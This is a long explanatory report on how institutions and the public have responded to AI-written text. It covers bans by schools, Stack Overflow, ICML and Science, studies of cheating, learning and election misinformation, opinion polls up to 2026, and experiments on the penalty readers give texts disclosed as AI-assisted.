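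Since 2023, child development, privacy and distrust of technology companies had overtaken cheating and factual errors as reasons for concern. In *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), Mayor Zohran Mamdani compares AI to a kitchen stove, which a six-year-old should not use but a 16-year-old can learn to use. He also says he has yet to see a study, apart from company-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits younger pupils. The lack of such evidence does not show that AI harms them, but it is reasonable to ask for evidence of a benefit before buying software for 600,000 children.

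Critics attacked the new policy from both sides. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that it felt like a "knee-jerk reaction" and that richer children would learn to use AI at home while poorer ones fell behind. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants more caution, complained that the high school pilots would make students guinea pigs. A complete ban is also very hard to carry out because so many educational programs now contain AI, as Klein (2026) explained in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

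The sequence does not settle whether the Dutch researchers' third explanation, a panic delayed until children were involved, is right. The new policy focuses on young children and followed a wider backlash against screens in schools. But officials consulted for months and included exceptions and a review, which people in a panic do not usually do.

### A forum, a conference and a family of journals

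Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers, acted first. On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, the site's moderators temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT. They explained that these answers were often wrong but usually looked right, and that people were posting thousands of them. Anyone could produce one in seconds, while an expert volunteer might need many minutes to find the mistake.

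Later research supported the moderators. Kabir and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the site and found incorrect information in 52 per cent of its answers. In a small test, 12 programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer about a third of the time and often missed the errors. The temporary ban became a standing rule against all AI-written answers. Moderators went on strike in the summer of 2023 after the company told them to stop removing posts merely because they suspected AI, but the rule remained in place.

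Stack Overflow's ban on chatbot text protected the quality of its answers. The original reason for the ban has weakened, because current models make far fewer programming errors than ChatGPT did in 2022. Another reason remains, since anyone who wants a chatbot's answer can now ask a chatbot. Many programmers do, and the ban could not keep them on the site. The number of new questions fell from around 200,000 a month at its peak in 2014 to a few thousand by the end of 2025.

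The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main conferences for AI researchers, included a similar rule in its 2023 call for papers. It prohibited text from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, except as part of an experiment. Researchers protested in early January, particularly on behalf of those who write in English as a second language. The organisers then explained that they were prohibiting only text produced entirely by a model (AI-written text), and that authors could still use one to edit their own writing (AI-assisted text). They said it was unclear who owns AI-written text and whether it counts as original, and promised to reconsider the rule. For the 2024 conference they let authors use generative AI in writing as long as they took full responsibility for the result, and the conference has kept that approach since.

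*Science* was stricter. Its editor-in-chief announced the policy on 26 January 2023 in an editorial, *ChatGPT is fun, but not an author* (Thorp, 2023). Authors already had to certify that their work was original, and Thorp considered text from ChatGPT to be plagiarised from ChatGPT. Becker's Hospital Review's *ChatGPT can't be an author, scientific journal editors and publishers say* quotes the new rule, which banned AI-written text, figures and images and treated violations as scientific misconduct, like doctored images. It exempted data that researchers had deliberately generated with AI in order to study it, according to The Independent's *Scientific journals ban ChatGPT use by researchers to author studies*.

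Thorp had some evidence of a threat. Climate Foresight's *Bot or scientist?* describes a study he cited, in which academic reviewers caught only 63 per cent of the abstracts that ChatGPT had written. That shows editors would struggle to spot AI-written text and to enforce a ban on it.

In November 2023 the journals reversed the policy. Authors may now use AI to help write a paper if they disclose and describe its use, but they still cannot list AI as an author, and AI-generated images need special permission. In Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*, Thorp and a fellow editor recall starting with a "very restrictive stance" while they watched how scientists responded.

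| Institution | First rule | What happened next | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | ChatGPT blocked unless a school requests access, December 2022 | Reversed in May 2023 | No generative AI for pupils up to Grade 8; limited use in high school |
| Stack Overflow | Temporary ban on ChatGPT answers, December 2022 | Extended to all generative AI | Ban on AI-written answers |
| ICML | No text written entirely by a language model, for the 2023 conference | Relaxed for the 2024 conference | Allowed, with authors fully responsible |
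| *Science* journals | No AI-written text or images, January 2023 | Relaxed in November 2023 | Allowed with disclosure; images restricted |

### Did cheating surge?

Teachers' most common fear was that students would stop writing their own essays. *The Atlantic* published "The College Essay Is Dead" within a week of ChatGPT's release.

Early evidence suggested that ChatGPT had not increased cheating. Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University had access to anonymous surveys of cheating that began before ChatGPT existed. In most years, between 60 and 70 per cent of American high school students admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. In 2023, across more than 40 schools, the figure was about the same or slightly lower. Newspapers reported that fears of AI cheating had been overblown.

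That was a fair reading of the first few months, but the measure could easily miss a change because it counted students who had cheated at all, in any way. A student who switched from copying a friend's homework to copying from a chatbot would count once in each year, even if he was now cheating on far more of his work. The schools had also volunteered for the surveys, and in early 2023 many teenagers had not yet tried ChatGPT.

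Students' use of AI has grown sharply since then. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for its 2025 report and found that 88 per cent had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Most used it to explain ideas or summarise articles, which many universities allow, but 18 per cent had put AI-written text directly into their work. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers in the autumn of 2025, just over half said they had used a chatbot for schoolwork, and about one in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with one.

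Proven cases of AI cheating have risen too. *The Guardian* asked British universities for their records and found 5.1 cases per 1,000 students in 2023–24, up from 1.6 the year before. Ordinary plagiarism fell from 19 cases per 1,000 students in 2019–20 to 15.2 in 2023–24. Some cheats had presumably switched to AI. These figures count only students whom universities caught, and using AI is much harder to prove than copying from a website.

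Little evidence so far supports the prediction that many honest students would start cheating. The worry that take-home essays would stop being good evidence of what a student can do has held up much better. New York's 2023 block on ChatGPT could do almost nothing about that problem, because students write those essays outside school.

### Did AI misinformation flood the 2024 elections?

Around half the world's population lived in countries that held national elections in 2024, and many people expected the campaigns to be full of convincing lies made with AI. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used a copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the primary.

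No flood of AI misinformation followed. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but independent researchers found much the same. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections that the magazine *Wired* had collected. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as when candidates used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

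The flood of misinformation that people predicted for the 2024 elections didn't happen, though the evidence for this is best for fake pictures and voices, which people notice and report. An AI-written post looks like any other post, so nobody knows how many there were. There is also no guarantee that later elections will go the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with chatbots and found that the conversations changed people's opinions. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

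### Does writing with AI weaken learning?

New York cited harm to learning as a reason for both bans. Almost no research on the question existed in January 2023, and the best-known study since then is weaker than readers might expect given its fame.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Your Brain on ChatGPT* in June 2025. They asked 54 adults from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions while wearing caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and the rest had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

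Headlines announced that ChatGPT was rotting people's brains, although Kosmyna's team had asked journalists not to use such language. The study did not test whether anyone had learned less about the subject or become a worse writer. People who compose less will naturally show less of the brain activity that goes with composing, and will struggle to quote sentences they did not write. Only 18 participants returned for a fourth session, in which nine ChatGPT users had to write alone and nine unaided writers got ChatGPT. Stankovic and colleagues later criticised the sample size, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting. The failure to quote is the most useful result here because it is close to Socrates' fear that the supposed author of an essay would be unable to speak for it.

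Other experiments measured learning more directly. Fan and colleagues (2024) had 117 university students write and then revise an essay, with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a set of writing tools, or with no help. Those with ChatGPT improved their essays the most but did not learn significantly more about the topic than the others, so a teacher who marked only the essays would have wrongly concluded that they had learned more.

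The strongest evidence of harm comes from a mathematics trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when those students took an exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than the group without AI. The students who got hints did about as well in the exam as the group without AI.

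At least one large experiment, however, suggests that practising with AI can improve people's own writing. Lira and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 adults practise writing cover letters. Those who practised with AI later wrote better letters without it than those who had practised alone, apparently because they had seen good examples. But a cover letter is short and formulaic, and learning to write one is different from learning to build an argument.

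The trials suggest that AI harms learning when it does the work the student was supposed to practise, and can help when it gives hints or examples. That is a better argument for rules about how students use AI than for a ban on a website. Hardly any of this research involved children under 14, the group that New York's current ban covers.

### When a short ban is worth its cost

Whether each ban was an overreaction depends on what the people who imposed it could have known at the time. The Turkish trial and the Stanford survey were not yet available in January 2023.

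A ban that an institution later lifts can still have been a good decision. Suppose there is a chance p that unrestricted use of a new tool does net harm of H a month, and otherwise it brings a net benefit of B a month. A ban that fully stops its use while the school finds out which is true makes sense if

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If a tool has a 30 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm and a 70 per cent chance of bringing 20 units of benefit, the expected harm is 30 and the expected benefit is 14, so a school should ban the tool temporarily. In seven out of ten such cases, the school will discover that the tool was beneficial and lift the ban. Critics will then call those seven bans a panic, although they were sensible when the school imposed them.

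But the argument holds only if the ban prevents the harm, the institution uses the time to learn something, and no milder rule would work nearly as well.

Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers was the most clearly proportionate of the early responses. Moderators could already see the harm these answers were doing, and the ban restricted programmers little because they could still use ChatGPT elsewhere. It was not an overreaction in 2022, though whether to keep the same rule for today's models is a separate question.

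Of the four responses, *Science*'s ban is the most likely to have been an overreaction. Two days earlier, *Nature* had announced a milder rule that let authors use such tools if they disclosed it and did not list the tools as authors. Under *Science*'s rule, scientists could be found guilty of misconduct for something reviewers often could not detect, and people writing in a second language were burdened most. In the ban's defence, a journal can relax a strict rule more easily than it can retract papers, and this one lasted less than ten months. ICML's rule had the same fault until the organisers clarified it, after which it was little burden to authors.

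New York's first ban was too weak to be much of an overreaction. It barely hindered students who had phones, and schools that wanted ChatGPT could ask for it. It probably did the most harm to students who had no other way to try the software and to teachers who took it as a signal to stay away. The department used the time to consult teachers and technology companies, but it did not measure the block's effects.

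It is too early to judge the 2026 ban. State senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, said at the announcement that New York had waited for more than a decade of evidence before restricting phones in schools and should not wait that long again. But the school consultant José Picardo warns in *AI and the anatomy of a moral panic* (2026) that rules written during a panic tend to outlive it. New York's rule at least has an end date, and Samuels, in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, promises recommendations from an advisory group in April 2027.

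The city may not learn much from the year, however. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay and supports a moratorium, said in the Associated Press's *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students* (2026) that a year was "not nearly enough time". City officials have also admitted that they have little data on how much AI their schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Without those figures, the advisory group will find it hard to tell what the ban changed.

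## Has worry about AI fallen as its use has grown?

Grady and Castro predicted that fear of generative AI would subside as people used it. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and use has risen every year since 2023. Worry fell at first, then rose again, and is now highest among young adults, who use chatbots more than older people do.

Most of this evidence is only indirectly about AI-written text. Pollsters usually ask about "AI", which one person might take to mean faked videos and another a chatbot that drafts the office newsletter. In July 2026, Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* found that 73 per cent of American adults used AI at least once a month and that 62 per cent opposed building more data centres. Someone can oppose data centres without minding AI-written text, or the reverse.

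### How many people write with it

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans about ChatGPT every year since 2023. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 44 per cent used it in February 2026, up from 18 per cent in 2023, although the wording of the question changed slightly in the last year. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports in its *AI Adoption Report* (2026) that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025.

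When Quinnipiac University (2026) polled Americans in March, 51 per cent had used AI to research a topic, but only 28 per cent had used it to write something. The University of South Carolina's *AI Public Opinion Tracker at USC*, which repeats its survey every few months, found that the share of adults who used AI to create communication content rose from 28 per cent in June 2024 to 41 per cent in December 2025.

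Use is much higher among people who write for a living, at least in Denmark. In late 2025, TEXT, a research centre at Aarhus University, surveyed 155 communication professionals, including speechwriters, copywriters and journalists, and 364 high school students (TEXT, 2026). Ninety-two per cent of the professionals used AI at work and 49 per cent used it for first drafts. Among the students, 78 per cent used it for schoolwork and 32 per cent for first drafts. Most people in both groups said they nearly always edited the results extensively. Much of what they produced was therefore probably closer to AI-assisted than AI-written text. The survey relied on self-reports, and TEXT recruited the professionals through one consulting firm and some of the students through an academy for talented pupils.

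### Resistance in scientific abstracts

Surveys of use depend on people's honesty and memory. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, instead looked for traces of AI in published work. They followed 71,133 scientists who had published at least one English-language paper as first author every year from 2023 to 2026.

Their software gave each abstract a score from 0 to 1 according to how closely its wording resembled text from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They classified an abstract as AI-assisted if it scored 0.1 or more. A statistical model then estimated how likely each abstract was to fall into that class, given facts such as the author's field, country and career length, the size of the team and the date. An author's "resistance" is the average, over that person's abstracts, of

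predicted probability − actual result,

where the actual result is 1 for an abstract classified as AI-assisted and 0 for any other. Suppose a chemist publishes four abstracts, each with a predicted probability of 50 per cent, and the software classifies one of them as AI-assisted. The predicted share is 0.50 and the actual share is 0.25, so the chemist's resistance is 0.25. A positive score means fewer signs of AI than the model expected.

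In 2023–2024, 52.9 per cent of the scientists had a positive score. The share fell to 44.1 per cent in 2025 and 37.2 per cent in 2026. Resistance lasted longest in mathematics and physics, where more than half of the scientists who started with a positive score kept it in both later years. In computer science, engineering and business, about a quarter or fewer did. Scientists were less resistant later if they had a collaborator whose early score was zero or below, perhaps because they learned from that person or because the collaborator edited the abstract.

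These percentages are the share of scientists who appeared to use AI less than predicted, not the share who avoid it. Chen and colleagues adjusted the predictions for 2025 and 2026 to match how common AI-like abstracts had become, so a scientist could use more AI every year and still score above zero by using less than similar colleagues. The share can still fall, partly because many authors publish only one or two papers a year. An author with a single abstract gets a positive score whenever the software does not classify it as AI-assisted, which becomes less common as AI-like wording spreads. When Chen and colleagues used a fixed threshold instead of predictions, the share of authors below it also fell.

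The word "resistance" also implies an attitude, which the study did not measure. A mathematician with a high score may disapprove of AI, lack access to it or be content to write without it, while a biologist who dislikes AI may still have a low score because a journal wants better English. The study is good evidence that fewer scientists are abstaining from AI, but it cannot show whether their disapproval is also declining.

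### A forecast that failed

The most useful American opinion series comes from Gallup and Bentley University, which have asked each year since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The table shows the answers, from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Gallup (2024), alongside Pew's figures for ChatGPT use.

| Year | Adults who use ChatGPT | Adults who say AI does more harm than good | Same answer, ages 18–29 |
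|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| 2025 | 34% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 44% | 39% | 47% |

In the summer of 2025, these figures seemed to support the idea that familiarity calms people. ChatGPT use had nearly doubled in two years, and the share who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen by nine points. Someone who expected the fall to continue in a straight line would have calculated

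(31 − 40) ÷ 2 = −4.5 points a year, and 31 − 4.5 = 26.5 per cent for 2026.

The actual figure was 39 per cent, 12.5 points higher and almost back to its 2023 level. Each of the last two surveys covered more than 3,000 people, so chance is very unlikely to explain an eight-point rise in a year.

The straight line was a poor summary even of the years it was based on, because the entire fall happened between 2023 and 2024 and the figure did not change the following year. A forecast that it would stay at 31 per cent would have been wrong by eight points instead of 12.5. Extending the latest rise, which would give 47 per cent for 2027, would be just as rash.

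Young adults barely took part in the early improvement, which Gallup attributed mostly to people over 30. The share of 18- to 29-year-olds who saw more harm than good then rose from 27 to 47 per cent in two years, far too fast for generational turnover to explain. Smiley and Fisher's research would suggest the opposite trend, since it found that people are more sceptical of a technology the later in life they meet it. In February 2026, Pew also found that 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 and over.

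### Other polls, and other countries

Quinnipiac's polls show a similar change. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. For education, that share rose from 54 to 64 per cent. Over the same period, the share who volunteered that they never used AI fell from 33 to 27 per cent. Quinnipiac's figures for harm are higher than Gallup's partly because Quinnipiac did not offer "equal amounts" as an answer.

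Much of the rise seems to have come from undecided people becoming critics. On AI's effect on daily life, the share who gave no opinion fell by seven points, from 18 to 11 per cent, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only four, from 38 to 34. These totals suggest that relatively few enthusiasts changed sides, though Quinnipiac did not necessarily interview the same people both times.

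Since before ChatGPT's release, the health-research group Research!America has asked people whether AI mainly offers great potential to improve their lives or poses significant risks to them. Its report *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) shows that the share who chose the risks rose from about 33 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share who chose the potential fell from about 52 to 43 per cent.

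Many Americans also think AI is developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll by the AP-NORC Center in which 64 per cent of adults said so and 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was too fast. People who think so don't necessarily want to do without AI, however. A novelist might welcome today's chatbots and still be uneasy about what will replace them.

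*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares a survey of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with a survey of about the same number in the summer of 2023. Respondents said whether AI should make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted humans to decide without any help from AI rose from 18 to 26 per cent. By the second survey, about 45 per cent had tried ChatGPT. Other events between the surveys may have affected the answers, and none of the seven decisions involved writing.

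The South Carolina tracker, however, found that positive views of AI's effect on society had increased since mid-2024 and reached a majority in December 2025. In November 2025, NORC found that 54 per cent of Americans expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years and 37 per cent expected it to make society better. People may think AI does some good now and still fear what it will do later, but such a large gap between two national surveys is a reason not to rely on any single question.

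Online discussion has not clearly moved towards trust or distrust. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 posts from 39 AI-related forums on Reddit, written between November 2022 and June 2025. About 31 per cent expressed trust in generative AI, 26 per cent expressed distrust and most of the rest expressed neither. Trust remained slightly more common than distrust throughout, with brief changes around product launches. People who join AI forums are unlikely to be typical of the public, and the posts were written before opinion worsened in the 2026 polls.

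Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in much of Asia and Latin America are more likely on average to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to feel excited about products that use it. Europeans and North Americans tend to be more nervous. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of people in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as China its samples are more urban and better educated than the population, which probably exaggerates the contrast. Even so, wider use of chatbots does not automatically bring the growing unease seen in the United States.

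### Why use and worry can rise together

People do not always use a tool because they like it. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which half of American employees used AI at work in February 2026, up from 21 per cent in mid-2023. An accountant whose manager expects her to use a chatbot counts as a user whatever she thinks of it. A student may feel similar pressure if everyone else in the class has one. One of the Danish students wrote of AI, "It has become the easy choice without being the best choice."

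Worry also seems to do little to stop people from using AI. Researchers at the University of South Carolina tested which attitudes and characteristics predicted use of ChatGPT and similar tools, and found that fears about jobs, disinformation and democracy made no significant difference. If anxious people are about as likely to use AI as calm ones, a rise in use is weak evidence that anxiety has fallen.

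Jobs are the most obvious reason for the recent increase in worry. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent in less than a year. Among employed Americans, the share at least somewhat concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. Gallup found that 75 per cent of 18- to 29-year-olds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 62 per cent in 2025.

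This could explain why young people have become so negative. In Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski suggests that they are angry because AI threatens entry-level jobs, and points out that the oldest members of Generation Z, who are in their late twenties, are the angriest. The explanation is plausible, but it does not fully fit Research!America's 2026 poll, in which 60 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 chose the statement about risks, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 25 to 34. If jobs are the main cause, though, practice with chatbots will not necessarily reassure people, because a copywriter who finds that a chatbot writes good copy has more reason to worry.

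Familiarity can also reveal a tool's faults. In the Danish survey, 47 per cent of the professionals had low confidence in the reliability of AI's output and 9 per cent had high confidence, although 82 per cent said AI had made them more productive. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), a survey of more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, found that the share who agreed that AI helps them work faster had fallen by ten points in a year, to 56 per cent. In the Reddit study, personal experience was the most common reason people gave both for trusting AI and for distrusting it.

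The main evidence against this explanation is that frequent users like AI much more than other people do. In NORC's November survey, 66 per cent of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19 per cent of people who never used it. Gallup found that 18 per cent of young daily users felt angry about AI, against 59 per cent of young non-users. But people who like AI are also more likely to use it every day, so these gaps do not show that using AI improves people's opinion of it. The share of young daily users who felt excited about AI also fell by 18 points in a year.

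NORC's figures allow a rough estimate of how much greater use of AI could have reduced worry about it. Between August and November 2025, the share of people who used AI daily rose from 19 to 21 per cent, and the share who never used it fell from 42 to 38 per cent. If people who began using AI more often had immediately adopted the August views of those who already used it that much, and no one else had changed their mind, the share who expected AI to make society worse would have fallen by a little less than one point. It actually rose from 51 to 54 per cent, though a change that small could be due to chance. Even on the generous assumption that opinions change as soon as use does, the effect was so weak that a modest amount of bad news could have outweighed it.

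AI has also changed much faster than earlier technologies. A radio in 1940 did much the same thing as a radio in 1930, so listeners had time to get used to it. Someone who told Gallup in 2023 that AI was harmless was judging a chatbot that often made simple mistakes. By 2026, respondents were judging software that can do a day's worth of a programmer's work, which could alarm even people who had got used to the earlier chatbots.

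### Acceptable for ideas, less so for the finished text

The South Carolina tracker has some of the few results directly about writing. Its respondents say whether professionals may use AI for particular tasks. A strong majority accepts using it to generate ideas and to translate or summarise, and this acceptance has grown since the earlier surveys. A smaller majority accepts using it to create communication content. Opinion of AI as a writer's assistant may therefore have improved while opinion of AI in general got worse.

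Nearly half of people who did not use AI for work or study gave lack of trust as their main reason in December 2025, up from about a quarter a year earlier. This does not mean more Americans distrust AI, because the group of non-users shrank over the same period. People who simply had not got round to trying AI were probably the first to start using it, which left a larger share of people with objections among the remaining non-users.

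People who use AI can also object to it. Gallup asked young American workers whether they would trust work more if someone did it with AI or without it. Sixty-nine per cent chose work done without AI and 28 per cent chose work done with it, although about half of the young people in the survey used AI every week.

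## Do readers mark down a text when they learn that AI helped write it?

Gallup asked young workers a general question about work done with AI, and people may react differently to an actual letter or story. Experiments test that reaction directly. Researchers take one text and tell a random group of readers that AI wrote it, and another group that a person did. The words are identical, so apart from chance, any difference in the average ratings must come from the label. The gap is called the disclosure penalty:

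average rating under the human label − average rating under the AI label.

Most of the experiments cannot show whether the AI label lowers ratings, the human label raises them, or both, although the word "penalty" suggests only the first.

### Stories and poems

One of the longest series of these experiments began with *Art-ificial Intelligence* by Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023). They had ChatGPT write six short pieces, half fiction and half non-fiction, about the moon landing, the Mona Lisa and the pilot Amelia Earhart's disappearance. Each of 1,383 American readers saw one piece, credited either to ChatGPT or to "an author", and rated how good, creative and enjoyable it was from 1 to 7. The label made no significant difference to the ratings.

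Raj and colleagues then tested poems about regret, memory and impermanence on 1,342 readers. This time the AI label lowered ratings by 0.18 standard deviations for creativity and 0.14 for quality and enjoyment. These effects are small. If we picked one reader at random from each group, the one who believed a human wrote the poem would rate its quality higher about 54% of the time, ignoring ties, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Most of the drop came from poems in the first person. Readers who knew AI tools well seemed to mark those poems down less, which suggested that the penalty might fade as people got used to AI.

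The penalty did not shrink over the next 15 months. The published paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, from the poems in March 2023 to June 2024. The average penalty was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The team tried to reduce it by giving the AI a name and a face, by having people read about AI's emotional abilities, and by replacing human characters with animals, aliens or robots, but none of these worked reliably. The later experiments also did not confirm the hint about familiarity, since people who knew AI tools well were not consistently more lenient.

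We can't tell from the series whether the penalty grew, because the texts and questions changed between experiments. But the quality of the writing can't easily explain the result of the last experiment, which used five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022, presumably without any help from AI. Readers who thought AI had written the stories rated their appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who thought a person had. The drop was nearly the same, 0.390 points, when the label credited a person who had used AI.

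*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that readers rated both argumentative essays and stories lower when told that AI had helped write them, especially if it had supplied new content. Readers who knew about the AI also tended to disagree more with one another about a text's quality.

### Trust in the writer

Disclosing AI use can also lower readers' trust in the writer. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments in 2025, with more than 5,000 people according to Verdict, a business news site. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16 per cent less if the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20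 per cent less for using it. Neither example involves prose, but the experiments also covered a job applicant who admitted using AI for a cover letter.

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments, with 4,439 people, on how colleagues judge one another for using AI. Employees expected others to think less of them for it, and observers did think that an employee who got help from AI was lazier and less competent than one who got help from another source or none.

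Readers nevertheless say they want to know when AI helped write a text. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026), in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, either as an email to colleagues or as a social media post. They then told each reader that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine it, or that AI had written all of it. People found the messages that involved AI less trustworthy and less authentic, and were less willing to rely on them. They also thought it important for writers to disclose such help, although writers who expect this reaction would have a good reason not to.

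Not disclosing AI use is risky, as several people learned publicly in 2026. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when someone else exposes the AI use than when the writer discloses it, and they warn about this in an article on the University of Arizona website.

The amount of detail in a disclosure can also matter. In a study of news writing, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a one-line notice about AI did not lower readers' trust, but a detailed account of how journalists had used it did. Both made readers more likely to check the sources. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, so a newspaper that used the version most readers prefer would probably lose some of their trust.

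Lower trust does not always lead readers to reject the message. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The arguments changed people's views by almost ten points on average. Some labels credited AI and others a human expert. Most participants believed the label, but it did not affect how persuasive they found the argument, perhaps because people can weigh an argument without caring who made it.

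### When nobody mentions AI

Readers often prefer AI-assisted text when they don't know that AI helped write it. The largest blind comparison is in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* by Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026). In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on three political proposals. A chatbot then wrote another version from the person's paragraph, from their bullet points or just from a number showing how far they agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23 per cent of the time and usually changed very little.

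More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without any mention of AI. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions scored 23.4 points higher for being informative and 9.5 points higher for clarity. The writers also preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

In June 2026 Röttger and colleagues tested trust with real money. Each of 802 readers had 20 pence and could give any of it to the person who wrote a paragraph. The writer would receive three times the amount and decide how much to send back, so a larger gift meant more trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more on average when the writer had used AI, which they weren't told. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed AI use lost trust. The tasks were too different to compare the sizes of the two effects, but together the results suggest that readers lose trust because of the label rather than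 the prose.

These were ordinary people's paragraphs about politics, which are easier to beat than a good author's work. In 2024 Porter and Machery published a blind comparison of ChatGPT's poems with poems by Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and other famous poets. Readers with no special knowledge of poetry rated ChatGPT's higher, perhaps because they were easier to understand, though people who believed that a poem came from AI marked it down. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked expert judges, writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, to compare imitations of well-known authors. The experts strongly preferred imitations by other human writers to those by ordinary chatbots, but they preferred the AI's imitations after the researchers had trained ChatGPT on an author's collected works.

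### An apology and an instruction manual

The penalty depends heavily on what the text is for. For *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts of 18 kinds, including a thank-you letter, a diary entry, an encyclopedia article and a science-fiction scene. Participants rated the supposed author, then rated the author again after being told that AI had generated or edited a certain share of the sentences. The stated share ranged from none to all, although AI had written every text.

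The larger AI's share of the text, the less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable readers rated the writer. Likability and trust fell most for letters to friends. On a seven-point scale, likability fell about half a point more per question for letters than for factual texts, and trust a third of a point more. Perceived competence, however, fell less for letters than for factual texts.

Readers' comments explain the difference. One reader learned that AI had contributed 10 per cent of an apology and could not help questioning "whether it's truly sincere". Another learned the same about a guide to operating industrial equipment and did not change the rating, because AI seemed only to have filled in what a person had missed. The study did not give separate ratings for these two texts. It grouped the apology with a campaign speech and a comment on a news article, and that group lost no more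 trust than factual texts did. But Sahebi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Glikson and Asscher in which people found apologies written with AI less authentic and were less willing to forgive the sender.

A manual written with AI can also make readers uneasy. The most common complaint about factual texts was that the author might lack expertise, and one reader pointed out that nobody could tell whether the author had verified the information. An engineer can answer that objection by testing the instructions. Testing wouldn't help with an apology, because the recipient wants evidence that the other person thought about what they did. Etiquette writers recommend handwritten condolences for much the same reason.

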